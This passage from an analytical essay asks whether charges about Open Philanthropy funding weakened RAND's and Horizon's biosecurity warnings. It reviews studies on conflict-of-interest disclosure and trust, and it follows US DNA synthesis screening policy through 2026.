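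A brief from the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, cites a 2022 poll in which 48% of Americans called think-tankers and policy experts valuable to society, against 82% for doctors and 60% for lawyers. Among people who distrusted the experts, the most common reason was a suspected hidden agenda, followed by unclear funding. Reporters later made both complaints about Open Philanthropy's grantees. The poll therefore cannot show any effect of the coverage, but it suggests many readers were ready to believe the reporters.

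Some observers of think tanks would have predicted serious harm. LSE's *How funder pressures can torpedo the credibility of research* (2017) discusses New America, a Washington think tank that took money from Google and parted with a team that had criticised the company. The article warns that a single incident can "dramatically devalue" a think tank's credibility with policymakers, the media and the public. The warning is plausible but rests on one episode.

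### Experiments on funding and trust

Experiments give a rough idea of how much trust an expert loses when people learn who paid. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read short descriptions of research findings, rated how much they believed them, and then learned of a possible conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average.

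The loss of trust depended on the type of conflict. Trust fell by 34% when a company that used a trading strategy had given a research grant to someone studying that strategy, and by 40% when it had paid them a consulting fee. Political conflicts, such as an author's party membership and large donations, reduced trust by 17%. The amount of money had a small effect, since a hundredfold increase in the consulting fee, from $10,000 to $1 million, raised the loss of trust only from 37% to 44%. If officials react the same way, it hardly mattered to RAND's reputation whether reporters put its grants at $15 million or $25 million.

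Control over the research mattered much more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but it rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. Open Philanthropy had left the choice of studies to Jason Matheny, and RAND might have done well to publicise this reassuring fact.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Barrios and colleagues converted verbal answers into numbers, counting a reply that the conflict "somewhat" reduced trust as a 20% fall. Respondents also knew the survey was about conflicts of interest, and they gave their opinions both before and after hearing of one, which may have encouraged them to report a change. In January 2026 the researchers added a plan to compare separate groups instead, according to the study's registry entry, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest*.

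Alleging a financial conflict of interest can weaken belief in a scientific claim about as much as pointing out a flaw in the research. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students scientific claims, some followed by an attack on the research or the researcher. Pointing out a flaw, such as a missing control group, weakened belief in the claim by 0.44 standard deviations. Saying that the scientist had a financial conflict weakened it by 0.41, while calling the scientist sloppy made almost no difference. 1a3orn had criticized SecureBio's classroom exercise both for lacking a comparison group and for a financial conflict. Readers may have given the two complaints equal weight, although only the first shows that the result was unreliable.

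Professionals do not always react this way. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, the 206 who read a study abstract that disclosed industry funding rated its credibility 4.64 on average, and the 187 who read one without the disclosure rated it 4.76. Chance could easily explain the difference. Most earlier experiments had found some loss of trust, but *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, which summarises them, also reports that patients did not seem much less willing to join a trial whose researchers had conflicts. People can say they trust a source less and still use it, and a busy congressional office might well do the same.

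The experiment closest to the Washington case used working government analysts in British Columbia. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, the political scientist Carey Doberstein describes how he gave them excerpts of policy research and switched the named source for half of them. When he attributed a paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%. When he attributed a Toronto paper to a left-leaning think tank, the odds fell by 68%.

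The analysts were therefore discounting think tanks before anyone mentioned a donor. Doberstein makes an exception for the few think tanks with no obvious ideological leaning. RAND had long been one of them, but the charge of effective altruism threatened that status by attributing a known set of beliefs to its researchers. CSET had some protection because it could publish under Georgetown's name.

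The funders in these experiments were mostly companies with something to gain, and none was a foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe. In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans said they trusted findings less if industry had funded the research, while about half said federal funding made no difference. Open Philanthropy is neither a company nor a government, and Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes it harder to guess whether people would treat its grants more like industry funding or federal funding.

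### Telling people first

Most of the experts did not hide their funding, but officials and readers often learned of it from the press. Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing something damaging about yourself before anyone else does. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) report in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* that people generally judge wrongdoers more kindly when they confess than when someone else exposes them.

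In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some learned of it from an oversight committee and others from the politician. The researchers combined this with five similar experiments, some about doctors, and found that people trusted the person confessing more when he also explained why he had come forward or how he had discovered the problem, but did not see him as more expert. The comparison with Open Philanthropy's grants is loose because those grants were lawful, and an expert who mentions one has much less to confess.

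*Softening the blow* (2013) reports that self-disclosure softened bad news only for companies that already had a poor reputation. Companies with a good reputation fared about the same whether or not they disclosed the news themselves. RAND had a good reputation, so this result suggests that an early statement about its donors would have helped little.

A study of AI-written health messages suggests why experts might put off disclosure. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, those who learned at the start that AI had written a message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but their opinion of the institution did not fall. When people found out afterwards, their trust in the source fell considerably. Jeff Alstott faced a similar choice when he testified to the Senate in September 2023, although disclosing funding is not the same as disclosing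 AI authorship. Mentioning Open Philanthropy might have led senators to discount his warning, but because he left it out, the connection looked worse when Politico wrote about RAND three months later.

The clearest documented case of lost trust is the VentureBeat reporter who corrected her own article. She no longer thought quoting the RAND researchers was enough, so she looked for people outside the movement for her article the next month, *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*.

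Admitting weak evidence seems to harm researchers' reputations less than they fear. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies, with 702 participants in all, in which people found researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own work. When a co-author conceded that SecureBio's hackathon paper needed an internet-only group, she may have improved her standing with most readers, though perhaps not with 1a3orn.

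### Access after 2023

The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025 that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. The count covers the whole life of the programme, so some placements may predate Politico's first article, and it does not show whether any offices turned fellows away because of the coverage. Still, Republican offices were not refusing Horizon's fellows as a group two years after the story broke and a year after Senator Ted Cruz's letters.

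Michael Kratsios, from Horizon's board, became director of the new administration's White House science office, which handles policy on DNA screening.

RAND kept some access too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post report from August 2026, the small group working on biosecurity at the White House had included a part-timer from RAND, which Cruz had accused of writing Biden's AI policy to suit its friends. That doesn't necessarily mean the White House trusted RAND. The group also included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and an Air Force doctor, so the White House may have taken whoever was available.

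Open Philanthropy also kept funding RAND, and Horizon's income in 2024 was its highest yet. The coverage reports no federal contract that RAND lost because of the charges.

### The warning under a new president

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its biology provisions, on his first day back in office in January 2025. But on 5 May he signed an order on the safety of biological research and told officials to produce a stronger policy on screening purchases of synthetic DNA by August.

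Advocates quickly adopted his vocabulary. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the May order for an approach that "puts America First" by making it harder for bad actors to obtain genetic material for deadly pathogens. Alstott had asked the Senate for much the same safeguard in 2023, but he argued for it in terms of pandemics and catastrophic attacks.

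The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accepted the warning, stating that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the plan's main biosecurity proposals as stricter DNA screening, a way for suppliers to share data, and government tests of AI models for biological risks. CSIS also pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who usually opposes AI regulation, thought biological weapons deserved special attention.

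Nabi (2026) complained in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the plan initially provided no money, testing protocols or means of enforcement for the new evaluations. The administration was meanwhile proposing a 35% budget cut for the centre that would run them.

Senators from both parties took a similar position. In February 2026 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. On 4 June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, former officials and DNA companies in an open letter calling for such a law. Ossoff (2026), a Georgia Democrat, quoted the letter later that month when he wrote to Kratsios about the same danger.

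By August the White House was rebuilding its biosecurity work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. It also cites a Politico report of a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Officials had earlier opposed government oversight of unreleased AI models. They began to change their minds that spring, when new models proved able to break into computer networks, and came to support oversight. The revised DNA policy was a year overdue, so Kratsios's past connection with Horizon had evidently not been enough to get it finished.

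### Did the charges cause the setbacks?

The charges against RAND may have given Republicans another argument for revoking Biden's executive order, but Trump does not seem to have needed it. He had promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa on 2 December 2023, about two weeks before Politico's article on RAND, and his complaint was about censorship. He then revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The revocation is still the most plausible example of damage to the experts' message, because Cruz had used the charges to attack the order.

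The loss of biosecurity staff was more damaging in practice. Former officials told the Post that Biden's White House had built a biosecurity team of up to 30 people, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked only on biosecurity. They attributed this to cuts and reorganisations. The administration also removed everyone from the White House pandemic office, closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up parts of two other agencies that dealt with biological threats. This looks like a general reduction in government health expertise rather than a purge of effective altruists, since the administration also brought in someone from RAND.

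No public evidence ties either setback to the funding charges. Private motives are harder to rule out, since an official who distrusted RAND's donors would have had no reason to put it in writing. But in August 2026, the press reported that the White House had renewed its interest in biosecurity, and when Trump's officials attacked effective altruism by name the next month, they were arguing against a slowdown in AI development. They seem to have disliked the movement while still accepting one of its main warnings.

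### New messengers

One explanation is that new people and organisations began bringing the warning to officials, and their credibility affects how officials receive it. The open letter is the best evidence for this. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) identifies its organisers as the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. The full list of signatories in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) includes Gerald Parker, who had led biosecurity at Trump's National Security Council, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. A senator who distrusted Open Philanthropy could still trust one of the other signatories.

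Earlier advocates also signed, including Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, Kevin Esvelt and the head of SecureBio, as did Christine Wormuth, a former Army secretary who runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Wormuth separately argued in public that voluntary screening "can leave dangerous gaps". The organisers evidently did not consider these names too damaging to include. Nobody signed as a representative of RAND, CSET or Horizon, but that may only be because these institutions avoid lobbying for particular laws.

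The new messengers still have some connection to the old funding, since Open Philanthropy had supported the Institute for Progress, one of the two organisers. The AI companies had also taken up the subject by July 2023, when Dario Amodei gave the Senate his warning, before Politico published anything about Horizon.

Many signatories also had interests of their own. The letter proposes new duties for companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it, but none for AI developers. Some of those companies signed, including Twist Bioscience. Many of the largest suppliers already screen their orders, so a law would impose costs on competitors that do not. Critics had similarly complained that AI licensing would favor established companies.

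Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) answer in *Competitive Compliance* that free, open-source screening tools have made compliance much cheaper, so small suppliers could meet the rule too. They cite a British estimate that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for the rule. But their point about free tools is easy to check, and it makes DNA screening a weaker case of regulatory capture than a licence to train AI models would be.

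Experts outside these companies can also have a financial interest in biosecurity. Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID response and has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (August 2026) that he worried most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. Axios mentioned his company next to his first quotation, which is roughly the kind of disclosure critics had wanted reporters to make about RAND.

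The warning may also have survived because it came with a smaller request. In 2023 the same network was asking for security rules on model weights, compulsory testing and possibly a power to hold models back. The letter repeats only the request for DNA screening, describes the evidence on present danger as "genuinely mixed" and adds that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Officials could agree to that without deciding whether effective altruists were right about anything else. The evidence on AI had also grown stronger and the companies had tightened their own safeguards, so the new messengers do not fully explain why the warning survived.
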